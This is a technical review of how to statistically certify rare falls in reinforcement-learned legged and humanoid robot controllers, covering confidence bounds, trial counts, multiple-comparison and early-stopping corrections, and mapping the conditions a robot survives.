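# Probabilistic certification of rare falls in learned legged and bipedal robot controllers

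## Learned walking controllers and what a fall certificate states

A legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. ISO's draft standard *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, at committee stage in mid-2026, uses the term "actively controlled stability" to mean that the robot needs active control to remain balanced and could become unstable without power. The controller, also called the policy, makes these corrections by turning sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. In many current robots it is a neural network trained in simulation, and the better ones fall so seldom that a day of testing may produce no falls. Fall certification aims either to bound how often such a controller falls or to prove that it cannot fall under stated conditions.

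Industry has a practical reason to want such statements, because most factory machines become safe when someone cuts the power, but a walking biped collapses. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) describes how engineers rate the protective parts of ordinary machinery by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A Siemens reference design for an emergency stop comes to 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the whole chain from button to power switch. Nobody has established such a figure for the balancing controller of the humanoid that Ding and colleagues studied.

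### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a numerical reward. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (Belli, Modugno and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent example, a controller for the 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid. Its inputs are the torso's rotation rate, the direction of gravity relative to the torso, the joint angles and velocities, the previous command, a summary of the ten preceding readings, and the walking velocity the operator wants. It outputs a target angle for every joint fifty times a second, and a simple feedback loop at each joint converts the target into motor effort.

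Training ran on 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. Each tries to follow velocity commands and collects reward for following them while staying stable. Writing r_t for the reward at control step t and γ for a discount factor slightly below 1, the algorithm looks for network weights that maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It gathers a batch of simulated experience, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, and adjusts the weights to make the better actions more likely. It also limits how far each update can move the controller. A fall normally ends the attempt, so the controller gets no further reward. Some designers also add a penalty for falling. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, subtract 10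 from the reward.

No simulator matches the physical robot exactly, so engineers vary the physics between simulated robots, a practice called domain randomisation. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) varies the static friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.6 and the bounciness of contacts from 0 to 0.5, and shifts the torso's centre of mass sideways by up to 5 cm. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a delay between command and movement, whose minimum grows from two to five time steps during training. A controller that works across the whole range has a fair chance of working on the real robot, and in both the multi-gait work and that of Belli and colleagues, the trained network ran on hardware without further training.

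None of this aims directly at rare falls, because the training objective is an average. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), working at the robot maker ANYbotics, note in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* that rare but consequential failures can persist in controllers whose average performance is high. They steer training towards conditions where a second network predicts trouble. With this method, 4.8% of runs on simulated rough terrain weighted towards the harder levels still ended in failure, compared with 6.2% under another way of choosing training conditions.

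### Why the closed loop is hard to analyse

The object of study is the closed loop, in which the controller moves the robot, the robot's motion changes the sensor readings, and the readings determine the next command. The state of a robot with 29 joints includes 29 joint angles and 29 joint velocities. The torso's position and orientation add six numbers, and their rates of change add another six. The state therefore has 70 dimensions before counting the controller's memory of past readings, and a grid with ten values per dimension would have 10⁷⁰ cells.

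A legged robot moves smoothly between footfalls, but when a foot strikes the ground, the foot's velocity changes almost instantly, and a foot under load may grip or slide depending on friction. Engineers call such a system hybrid because continuous motion alternates with discrete events. The robot's later motion is quite different if a foot catches a stair edge than if it clears the edge by a millimetre.

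The neural network in the middle of the controller is hard to simplify. In the multi-gait work, it has hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, with more than 160,000 weights between those layers alone. The G1 controller of Belli and colleagues also has jumps of its own, because at each of eight stages it picks the highest-scoring of 1,024 learned motion codes, and a tiny change in a sensor reading can change which code it picks.

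The resulting behaviour can be erratic. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, pushed simulated bipeds at regular intervals. One robot survived at least 100 trials each of walking backwards at 0.2 m/s, stepping in place and walking forwards at 0.4 m/s, but fell in 2 of 5 trials when walking forwards at 0.2 m/s. Passing at two speeds is therefore weak evidence that a robot will pass at a speed between them. The same robot survived 100 trials of a 40 N push along its walking direction combined with 25 N from the left, but fell in 5 of 10 trials when the 25 N came from the right.

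### Falls, rollouts and the nominal distribution

A fall has to be defined as a condition that a computer can check. Banuş and colleagues count a simulated quadruped as failed if its body touches anything with more than 1 N of force, rolls beyond 0.8 radians or pitches beyond 1.0 radian. Ovinnikov and colleagues use only torso contact above 1 N on rough terrain. Not every failure is a fall. In *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026), a humanoid failed to complete 6.0% of its terrain trials but fell in only 2.4%. If a robot can get up again, the definition also has to specify whether a fall counts when the robot recovers. *ReLoco* (2026), which studies such a humanoid, separates continued walking from recovery followed by a return to the task. For certification, the simplest convention is to count the first fall, whether or not the robot recovers.

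A rollout is one run of the controller from a sampled starting condition until the robot falls or the run reaches a fixed time limit. Reaching the time limit can count as a success or a failure, depending on the task. On rough terrain, Ovinnikov and colleagues count 40 seconds without torso contact as a success, but in their stair-climbing test, where the robot must reach a goal, running out of time is a failure.

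A test also needs a rule for counting unfinished rollouts. In the rough-terrain test, each simulated robot runs for 60 seconds, and the count excludes rollouts interrupted by the end of the test. A robot that survives its first 40 seconds begins a second rollout with 20 seconds left, and that rollout is counted only if it ends in a fall. If falls are equally likely at any moment, this rule inflates the failure share by nearly half. The inflation matters little when ranking training methods, but it matters a good deal when estimating the fall probability.

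The nominal distribution is the probability distribution from which the test draws starting states, commands, terrain and pushes. The fall probability p is the chance that a rollout drawn from it ends in a fall. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, express this without equations of motion. A rollout starts from a randomly drawn state, and the simulator draws each next state given the current state and command. After T steps, the rollout is assigned a number J, which is 1 for failure and 0 for success. Then p is the probability that J = 1, so a rollout is equivalent to a toss of a biased coin, however complicated the robot is.

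The bias belongs to the controller and the nominal distribution together. Banuş and colleagues tested three training runs of their controller with sudden velocity changes in six directions and ten sizes, from 0.5 to 5.0 m/s, giving every combination equal weight. Average survival was 77.3%, a fall probability of 22.7%. Yet none of the 7,200 rollouts with pushes up to 2.0 m/s ended in a fall, so all the falls came from the larger pushes, which made up 60% of the grid and felled the robot 37.8% of the time. Let w be the share of rollouts that contain a larger push. Taking the risk from small pushes as zero,

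p = 0.378 × w.

With w = 0.6, this gives the published 22.7%. At a site where one rollout in a hundred includes a large push, the same controller has a fall probability of about 0.4%. If only one in a thousand does, the probability is about 0.04%. Banuş and colleagues treat the grid average as secondary for this reason. *ADP* (2026) reports the push size with its result, a 91.4% success rate for a humanoid at a velocity change of 3.0 m/s.

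Terrain has the same effect. Ovinnikov and colleagues' stair-climbing controllers succeeded in essentially 100% of rollouts at the easiest setting and 62.5% at the hardest, where the stairs and the commanded speed were more demanding.

### Point estimates and certificates

If N independent rollouts produce k falls, the point estimate of the fall probability is k/N. Belli and colleagues ran their velocity-following controller for 1,024 rollouts of 30 seconds and recorded 21 falls, an estimate of 2.1%. Another 1,024 rollouts would give a somewhat different estimate, and the true probability could be higher or lower.

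An upper confidence bound allows for that luck. Vincent and colleagues use a classical construction: take the largest fall probability q under which a result as good as the observed one would still have probability at least β. In symbols,

ε = the largest q for which P(at most k falls in N rollouts, if the fall probability is q) ≥ β.

With β = 0.05, the 21 falls in 1,024 rollouts give ε ≈ 2.9%. If the true fall probability were any higher, the chance of seeing 21 or fewer falls would be less than 5%. The gap between the observed rate and the bound widens when trials are few. *SOLO* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 69 successes in 70 trials of a physical humanoid, ten on each of seven terrains. The point estimate of failure is 1.4%, but the 95% upper bound is 6.6% if the trials are treated as independent draws from one distribution.

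A certificate (ε, β) is a statement that the robot's fall probability is at most ε, made by a procedure that errs with probability at most β. If the procedure were repeated many times with fresh rollouts, at most a fraction β of the resulting bounds would be too low. Vincent and colleagues checked this on simulated robots by computing the bound 1,000 times, each from a fresh batch of 100 rollouts, with β set to 0.2. As expected, some of the bounds fell below the true failure probability, but at least 80% did not.

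The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The rollouts must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, which a careful programmer can arrange. The simulator must also reproduce the randomness the robot will meet in use, which no simulator does exactly; this shortfall is the sim-to-real gap. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds regardless of the number of joints, the smoothness of the contacts or the inner workings of the network, but the number of rollouts required grows quickly as ε shrinks.

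### Falls per rollout, per step and per hour

Simulation studies report falls per rollout, machinery safety works per hour, and some of the theory of walking counts footsteps. Converting between them requires a constant hazard: a robot that is still upright has the same chance of falling in the next second however long it has already walked. If λ is the rate of falls per hour and T the length of a rollout in hours, then

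p = 1 − e^(−λT), and conversely λ = −ln(1 − p)/T.

When λT is small, p is approximately λT. At one fall per 1,000 hours, a 30-second rollout (1/120 of an hour) has a fall probability of p ≈ 0.001/120 ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁶. "Step" can mean either a footstep or one controller cycle. The table assumes two footsteps and 50 control cycles per second.

| Controller | Falls per hour | Per 30-second rollout | Per footstep | Per control cycle |
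|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues, point estimate | 2.5 | 2.1 × 10⁻² | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One fall per hour | 1 | 8.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One fall per 1,000 hours | 0.001 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

A 2.1% fall rate amounts to a fall every 24 minutes, though under demanding commands that included running at 3 m/s. One fall per 1,000 hours would be a rate about 2,500 times lower. The 1,024-rollout test could hardly measure a rate that low, because a controller that achieved it would complete the test without a fall more than 99 times in 100. Falls this rare would also seldom occur in training. The rough-terrain training runs of Ovinnikov and colleagues each used about 590 million control cycles, or some 3,300 hours of simulated walking, in which such a controller would fall about three times.

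The assumption of a constant hazard is often wrong, and the error can go either way. If rollouts begin in awkward random poses, falls cluster in the first seconds and the estimated hourly fall rate is too high. Sun and colleagues warn that short trials can make the estimate too low, because each reset clears small perception and control errors that would persist and compound over a long walk.

Variation between sites causes a subtler error when converting a fall probability per rollout to one per hour. Suppose the robot always falls within 30 seconds at 1% of sites and never falls at the rest. The fall probability per 30-second rollout is 1%, which converts to a 70% chance of a fall in an hour. That is right if the robot moves to a new random site every 30 seconds, but if it spends the whole hour at one random site, the chance is still 1%. A certificate for 30-second rollouts is therefore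 safest read as covering only that duration. A claim about hours needs either longer rollouts or evidence that the hazard is steady.

### Two questions about falling

Everything so far concerns how likely a fall is. This approach assumes a nominal distribution and allows falls if they are rare enough.

The other question is whether a fall is possible. The analyst assumes limits rather than probabilities, for instance that no push changes the robot's velocity by more than 2 m/s and that friction never drops below 0.4. The analyst then tries to show that no starting state and no sequence of disturbances within those limits leads to a fall, usually by computing or enclosing the reachable set, which is the set of all states the robot could enter. One sequence that causes a fall refutes the claim, however improbable it is. Weng and colleagues object that such proofs are only as reliable as the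 robot model they use. They also criticise giving a risk estimate alone, because it doesn't show the conditions under which the robot is unsafe.

The push tests of Banuş and colleagues show why estimating the probability of a fall differs from determining whether any push in a given range can cause one. For disturbances up to 5 m/s, the simulated robot fell many times, so some pushes in that range do cause falls, but the probability of a fall still depends entirely on how often large pushes occur. For disturbances up to 2 m/s, 7,200 rollouts without a fall support a low fall probability under that test's distribution. They don't rule out a fall from a push of, say, 1.9 m/s in an untested direction at the wrong moment in the stride.

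## How many trials are needed to bound a fall probability

A tester can produce an (ε, β) certificate just by counting falls. The number of rollouts needed depends only on ε, β and how many falls the tester will accept.

### When no rollout ends in a fall

If a controller has fall probability p, one rollout ends without a fall with probability 1 − p, and N independent rollouts all do so with probability (1 − p)^N. For a controller with p above ε, that is less than (1 − ε)^N. A tester who issues the certificate only after N fall-free rollouts therefore passes such a controller with probability below (1 − ε)^N. Requiring (1 − ε)^N to be at most β and taking logarithms gives the zero-fall rule:

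N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) uses the same formula in control theory to choose how many random disturbances to try before treating the worst result so far as a near-limit on performance. When ε is small, N is close to ln(1/β)/ε, or about 3/ε for β = 0.05.

| ε | N for β = 0.05 | N for β = 0.001 | Simulated time for β = 0.05, at 30 seconds per rollout |
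|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 69,075 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 690,773 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 6,907,752 | 25,000 hours |

Tightening the bound ε on the fall probability takes many more extra trials than raising the confidence level 1 − β. Cutting ε by a factor of 50 multiplies the number of trials by 50, while cutting β by the same factor, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000, multiplies it by 2.3.

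After N trials with no falls, the rule also gives an upper bound on the fall probability, ε = 1 − β^(1/N). In one simulation, Belli and colleagues raised the commanded forward speed in steps, holding each speed for five seconds. A version of their humanoid controller that used all eight code-selection stages had no falls at 3 m/s in 1,024 rollouts. At 95% confidence (β = 0.05), the chance of a fall during those five seconds is therefore at most 0.29%.

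For a target of one fall per 1,000 hours, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per 30-second rollout, the rule requires about 360,000 fall-free rollouts at β = 0.05, or 3,000 simulated hours. Under a constant hazard, a robot that falls λ times an hour survives H hours with probability e^(−λH), so the test takes ln(1/β)/λ hours regardless of rollout length. Running at real-time speed, 4,096 simulated robots would finish in about 44 minutes. One physical robot would have to walk without a break for 125 days.

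These figures assume independent rollouts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that trials on real robots may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Simulated rollouts can be correlated too. If 1,024 robots walk on only 32 random terrains, and the terrain alone decides whether a robot falls, the test contains only 32 independent trials. If no robot falls, the upper bound on the fall probability is then 8.9% instead of 0.29%.

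### When some rollouts end in falls

A test that allows no falls rejects many good controllers. In a 3,000-hour test, a controller that falls once per 1,000 hours passes 5% of the time, as intended, but one that falls half as often passes only 22% of the time. Alamo and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which the best possible design violates its specification 7.4% of the time and the limit is 10%. With β = 0.0001, a procedure that allows no violations would have at least a 98% chance of rejecting a million candidates in a row.

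The upper confidence bound from the previous section, known as the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson bound, removes the need for a perfect record. If N rollouts produce k falls, with k less than N, the bound ε is the solution of

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, with i running from 0 to k.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N rollouts end in a fall. The left side is the chance of k or fewer falls if the fall probability is ε. With k = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − ε)^N = β, which is the zero-fall rule. Software can compute ε as the 1 − β quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k.

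Vincent and colleagues prove that, whatever the true fall probability p, the bound is too low with probability at most β. Let k* be the smallest number for which the chance of k* or fewer falls is at least β under p. If the test produces k* or more falls, the chance of seeing that many falls or fewer is at least β under p. The bound is the largest fall probability with that property, so it is at least p. It can be too low only if the test produces fewer than k* falls, which has probability below β by the choice of k*.

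No non-randomised method improves on this bound. *Physical AI* describes a randomised version that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. Its bound is somewhat tighter, but two testers with the same data can report different bounds.

Belli and colleagues' velocity-following controller fell in 21 of 1,024 rollouts. The 95% upper bound on its fall probability is 2.9% per rollout, which under a constant hazard corresponds to about 3.6 falls an hour, or one every 17 minutes. More rollouts would bring the bound closer to the true value, but this controller falls too often to pass at one fall per 1,000 hours. A variant with code-selection stages trained by a different method fell in 10.2% of its 1,024 rollouts, with corresponding lower and upper bounds of 8.6% and 11.8%. The variant's lower bound is well above the first controller's upper bound, so luck is a poor explanation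 for the difference.

Allowing a few falls makes a test longer, but it gives a controller that falls less often than the target a better chance of passing. The table applies the exact bound to a target of one fall per 1,000 hours with β = 0.05. The last column gives the fall rate a controller must achieve to pass nine times in ten.

| Most falls accepted | Simulated hours | Fall rate that passes 90% of the time |
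|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | one per 28,000 hours |
| 1 | 4,700 | one per 8,900 hours |
| 3 | 7,800 | one per 4,400 hours |
| 10 | 17,000 | one per 2,400 hours |

If the test allows no falls, a controller's fall probability must be 28 times lower than the target for it to be fairly certain to pass. If the test allows ten falls, 2.4 times lower is enough, but the test needs nearly six times as many simulated trials. Before the test begins, the tester has to choose how many falls to allow.

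Vincent and colleagues ran their check of 1,000 repeated bounds on the Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where a rollout failed if the torso left its normal height range. They also tested the pass-or-fail decision on this robot, using 20 random sequences of motor commands. They ran each sequence in batches of ten rollouts and passed a batch if its bound on the failure probability was at most 30%, with β = 0.2. A batch could therefore pass with at most one failure. By the binomial formula, a sequence that fails exactly 30% of the time should pass 14.9% of the time, within the 20% that β permits. Over 1,000 batches per sequence, the pass rates closely matched the theory, and no sequence that should have failed passed more than 20% of the time. These failures were far more common than the falls a certificate would concern, and the commands didn't react to the robot's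 state. The experiments confirm the arithmetic of the bound, which is the same for rare falls, but they don't test a learned walking controller.

### Hoeffding's inequality and precise estimates

Hoeffding's inequality is a general result about averages of bounded quantities. Applied to falls, it limits the chance that the observed fall rate lies t or more below the true probability to e^(−2Nt²). If a test has no falls, bounding the fall probability by ε this way requires

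N ≥ ln(1/β) / (2ε²).

For ε = β = 0.001, this comes to about 3.5 million rollouts, while the zero-fall rule needs about 6,900. The ratio is 1/(2ε), so it grows as ε shrinks. The inequality requires so many more rollouts because it must also hold for a fair coin, whose outcomes vary far more than those of a robot that almost never falls.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for testing controllers whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. It uses the exact binomial bound for failures and Hoeffding's inequality for average reward, which isn't a pass-or-fail outcome. The best controller for a simulated Ant failed in 81 of 10,000 rollouts. The exact upper bound on its failure probability was 1.04%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would have given 2.3% at the same confidence.

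Estimating a small probability accurately takes more rollouts than bounding it. The standard error of the observed rate k/N is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(Np) when p is small. A relative error of 10% requires Np = 100, or about 100 falls. At p = 10⁻⁶ that takes 100 million rollouts, or about 95 years of simulated walking at 30 seconds each. The estimate then lies within 10% of the true value only about two times in three. Raising that to 95% takes about 384 million rollouts. A fall-free test can bound the same probability by two in a million with only 1.5 million rollouts.

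### The limit for any black-box test plan

If the controller is a black box, a tester who chooses scenarios cleverly to reduce the number of rollouts still learns only what happens in the scenarios tried. This is true even if the tester controls every detail of each scenario, including the sensor noise, and bases each choice on all earlier results.

We can divide the possible scenarios into M cells, each with a nominal probability slightly above ε, so M is about 1/ε. When we run the plan on a robot that never falls, which a useful plan should pass, the N tests enter at most N cells. The plan's chance of missing a cell, averaged over all the cells, is therefore at least 1 − N/M, or about 1 − Nε. Some cell has a chance of being missed at least as high as this average.

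Now take another robot that behaves identically except in that one cell, where it always falls. Its fall probability is just above ε, so it ought to fail the test. But whenever the plan misses the cell, the tester sees exactly the results that the perfect robot would have produced and issues the certificate. The certificate is then wrong with probability at least about 1 − Nε. Keeping this error within β requires, approximately,

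N ≥ (1 − β)/ε.

For ε = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05, the limit is 950,000 tests, about a third of what the zero-fall rule requires. Considering scattered failures raises the limit to about the zero-fall figure. If the scenarios are divided into a huge number of tiny cells, and the faulty robot falls in a random selection of them with total probability just above ε, each new cell tested has about an ε chance of being in the selection. The chance that N tests miss every failure is then about (1 − ε)^N, whichever cells are tested, so at least one particular selection has about that chance or more of being missed. Requiring (1 − ε)^N to be at most β gives the zero-fall rule. Plain random sampling is therefore about as good as any plan that assumes nothing about where the falls are, provided no single scenario has much probability of its own.

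*Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about testing whether a learning algorithm's predictions change much when one data point is removed. It proves that a simple binomial test is essentially optimal among black-box tests that are valid without any assumptions.

### Assumptions that beat the limit

Proving that part of the scenario space is safe is one way past the limit. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines such proofs with sampling for ordinary software. If a proof shows that all failures lie in a region of nominal probability w, the tester can sample only from that region and bound the failure probability there by ε/w. At β = 0.05, this reduces the number of failure-free trials needed from about 3/ε to 3w/ε. In the paper's example, certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes 3 billion runs by sampling alone, but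 3 million if a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs.

Suppose someone had proved that no push up to 2 m/s could make a robot fall, and suppose only one rollout in a hundred included a larger push. Certifying a fall probability of at most one in a million rollouts would then take 29,956 fall-free rollouts with large pushes, instead of about 3 million drawn from the whole nominal distribution. The proof is the hard part, since Ray and Thakkar's tool handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs, which are much simpler than a walking robot. A long run of fall-free tests with small pushes can't replace the proof.

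Smoothness would also help. If surviving one scenario guaranteed survival in all similar ones, a finite grid of tests could cover every scenario. This is risky to assume, since the biped that Weng and colleagues pushed at three walking speeds survived at 0 and 0.4 m/s but fell at 0.2 m/s. Other methods assume that near-falls carry information about falls, or that the tester knows which scenarios are risky and can sample them more often.

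A prior belief about the controller is also an assumption. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the Bayesian approach, in which the tester starts with a probability distribution over p and updates it after each result. If the prior density is proportional to (1 − p)^(b−1), then after N fall-free rollouts the probability that p exceeds ε is (1 − ε)^(N+b), so the prior has the same effect as b additional fall-free rollouts. A uniform prior has b = 1 and saves one rollout. To save a million, the tester would have to justify a prior that strongly favours tiny fall probabilities.

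### Choosing the best of several controllers

Developers often test several controllers and keep the one with the best result, which favours lucky results as well as good controllers. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical controllers, each given a bound from its own rollouts. The controller with the luckiest rollouts gets the lowest bound, but it is no safer than the others.

If each of m bounds holds with probability at least 1 − β and the rollouts are independent, all of them hold with probability at least (1 − β)^m. That is also the guarantee for the lowest one. With β = 0.05 and 20 controllers, confidence could drop from 95% to 36%. The worst case arises when the controllers are equally good. If one is so much better that it always wins, choosing it costs no confidence, but the tester can't know that in advance. The remedy is to compute each bound with a smaller error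 allowance,

β′ = 1 − (1 − β)^(1/m).

If the controllers share random seeds, their rollouts are not independent, and the tester should use the slightly stricter Bonferroni correction, β/m.

Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom, turning an egg of uncertain density and friction. They compared 20 movement plans using 30 rollouts of each. For each plan, they computed an upper bound on the cost that 70% of rollouts stay below, then selected the plan with the lowest bound. The selected plan's bound was supposed to be too low at most 20% of the time (β = 0.2). Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound exceeded this error rate, while the corrected bound met the target. The correction uses only the error rate of each bound, so it applies equally to bounds on fall probability.

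With this correction, the number of rollouts needed per controller grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, a result Alamo and colleagues derive for any finite set of designs. To certify ε = 0.001 with β = 0.05, the zero-fall rule requires 2,995 rollouts of a single controller, 5,965 of each controller when there are 20 candidates, and about 16,800 of each when there are a million. Treating the humanoid controller with 21 falls in 1,024 rollouts as the winner of a comparison with its variant raises its bound only from 2.9% to 3.1%.

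Correcting for multiple tests can change a decision even when it raises the bound only slightly. GS and colleagues tested their Ant controller under nine combinations of sensor and motor disturbance and divided an error allowance of 0.1 equally among them. In one combination, the controller failed in 464 of 10,000 rollouts. The observed rate of 4.64% was below their limit of 5%, but the corrected bound was 5.14%, so that combination did not pass. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the combination would have passed.

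A developer can avoid the correction by using one batch of rollouts to choose a controller and a fresh batch to certify it. If the controller fails and the developer retrains it, the next attempt needs another fresh batch and a smaller error allowance, because every attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Alamo and colleagues set the allowance for attempt j to 6β/(π²j²), which sums to β over infinitely many attempts. For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, their formula gives 3,494 fall-free rollouts for the first attempt and 8,099 for the tenth.

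### Stopping when the results look good

The exact binomial bound assumes that the tester fixed N in advance. A tester who keeps checking the bound and stops once it is low enough has many chances to stop when falls happen to be unusually rare. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on a method for ranking robot controllers, notes that this raises the false positive rate unless the tester corrects for it.

GS and colleagues list the smallest tests that certify a failure probability of at most 5% with a permitted error of β = 0.1: 45 rollouts with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. Each test is valid if the tester commits to it beforehand. But GS and colleagues also suggest running more rollouts only while certification still looks feasible, and they give no correction for doing so. A controller whose failure probability is just above 5% passes the 45-rollout test about 9.9% of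 the time. If the tester instead stops at the first of the four thresholds the controller meets, the controller passes about 20% of the time, twice the permitted error.

The same problem affects comparisons between controllers. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated a test for deciding whether a new robot controller should replace an old one, checking the results every 100 episodes up to 1,200. A standard test designed for a single check wrongly promoted the new controller 16.1% of the time, about three times the nominal rate. Two tests designed for repeated checks did so less than 1% of the time. When the new controller was 8 percentage points better, these two tests detected the improvement in 61% and 86% of cases.

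If the looks are few and planned, the tester can divide β among them. To certify ε = 0.001 with β = 0.05 in two looks, the tester assigns 0.025 to each. The controller passes at the first look if it has completed 3,688 rollouts without a fall. Otherwise, testing continues to a total of 5,570 rollouts, and the controller passes if it has fallen at most once in that total.

Checking the bound after every rollout requires a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − β. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of neural networks, builds one by allowing an error probability of 6β/(π²n²) for the bound after n trials. Combined with the zero-fall rule, this schedule requires about 23,600 fall-free rollouts for ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, nearly eight times as many as the fixed-size test. More refined sequences need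 fewer rollouts. Stopping early to reject a controller requires no correction, because it can only reduce the number of certificates issued.

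## Mapping the speeds, slopes and pushes a robot survives

A risk estimate alone doesn't show which conditions are unsafe for a robot, so Weng and colleagues designed a testing method that maps the conditions under which the robot seldom falls. The method also gives a bound ε on the probability that a test run starting from those conditions ends in a fall.

### Operating spaces and almost safe sets

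The tester first chooses an operating space, defined by a few quantities that describe the task. To study changes of speed, each point in the space can be a pair of speeds, the robot's current walking speed and the speed it has to reach. The method treats everything else, including friction and the phase of the stride, as random disturbances and assumes their distribution is fixed.

Small cells then cover the space. Each cell surrounds a centre, and a resolution δ limits how far the cell extends from it in each dimension. If both speeds run from 0 to 1 m/s and the centres are 0.2 m/s apart, there are 6 × 6 = 36 centres.

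Ideally the map would show a safe set, a region from which no run ever ends in a fall. Weng and colleagues relate this to a forward invariant set, meaning a set of states that the robot never leaves once inside it, under the assumed disturbances. No finite number of black-box tests can establish such a property, so they settle for an almost safe set. A region qualifies if it meets two conditions:

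- The cells around a finite list of centres inside the region cover all of it.
- A run from a centre drawn at random from the list ends in a fall with probability at most ε.

The tester checks an already proposed region by running the robot from randomly drawn centres and applying the zero-fall rule. With ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001, 342 runs without a fall are enough.

### How the algorithm draws the map

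Usually nobody knows the right region in advance. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, show that two obvious ways of searching for it can go wrong. Deleting the whole cell around every failed starting point can remove safe conditions along with unsafe ones. Growing a region outwards from one safe point may never find a second safe region that is cut off from the first. Their algorithm therefore adds and deletes cells as it goes. The version for legged robots repeats these steps:

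1. Draw a centre at random and run the robot from it for up to 10 seconds.
2. If the robot falls, delete the centres along its path and every centre that earlier runs linked to them. Start the next runs from the remaining centres closest to that path, where more falls are likely. Reset the success counter to zero.
3. If the robot stays up but reaches conditions that no cell covers, add a centre there, link it to the starting centre and reset the counter.
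4. If the robot stays up within the covered region and no retests are outstanding, add one to the counter. Stop when it reaches 342.

The links matter because conditions change during a run. If a run from one centre reached conditions that later produce a fall, a robot starting from that centre could fall the same way.

### Six controllers in four operating spaces

Weng and colleagues tested six controllers in the MuJoCo simulator. The robots were Rabbit, a biped that moves only in a vertical plane; Cassie, a biped that moves in three dimensions; and Digit, a humanoid. Four of the controllers were trained with reinforcement learning. The other two, one for Cassie and one for Digit, used hybrid zero dynamics, a model-based method for designing gaits.

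In the speed-change test, Rabbit could accelerate to up to 1.5 m/s but fell easily when it had to slow abruptly from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s. One learned Cassie controller was safe only when the new speed was close to the old one. The two model-based controllers had maps of similar size, but one was better at abrupt acceleration and the other at abrupt braking, so map size alone doesn't show which robot is safer. Only one learned controller for Digit and one for Cassie handled both acceleration and braking throughout their speed ranges.

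These two went on to a harder test, in which the commanded speed switched back and forth between the lowest and highest speeds the robot could track. The map covered the current speed, the switching frequency and whether the robot was accelerating, braking or walking steadily. Cassie, controlled by a recurrent neural network, fell in a middle band of switching frequencies at every speed. It followed the command when switching was slow and kept roughly its current speed when switching was very fast, so testing only those extremes would have missed the problem. Weng and colleagues add that a physical Digit running the manufacturer's own controller could also fall when an operator moved the joystick back and forth frequently, though a firmware update seems to have fixed this.

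On slopes, the learned Digit controller was safe in every condition where the model-based one was, and in some others, so this is a rare case where one controller is clearly safer than the other.

The push test applied a force to the torso every two seconds while the robot walked at a steady speed. Cassie's learned controller resisted pushes from the left better than pushes from the right at 0.2 m/s, but the reverse was true at 0.4 m/s. Without pushes, the robot drifted left at the lower speed and right at the higher one, by less than 5 cm in 10 seconds. Weng and colleagues think this drift likely explains the asymmetry.

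Maps of this kind take little simulated time to produce. For the learned Digit controller, the first three operating spaces took 619 runs each on average, or at most an hour and three-quarters of simulated time. Of these runs, 116 ended in a fall or failed to start properly. For the speed-change and periodic-command tests, five repetitions with different random seeds gave identical maps for each controller. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but all five maps could still be wrong in the same places.

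The paper gives ε as 0.05 in its text on the speed-change and periodic-command tests, but as 0.02 in the map captions. The final check would need only 135 runs at 0.05, but the number in the paper's discussion is 342, more than half of the total, so the maps probably use 0.02.

### What a point on the map guarantees

The bound applies only to runs that start at the cell centres, and the robot can behave differently between them, as the pushed biped did when it fell only at 0.2 m/s. With δ = 0.2 m/s, centres at 0 and 0.4 m/s cover every speed between them. A map with only those two centres would meet the definition and show 0.2 m/s as safe, although no run had started there.

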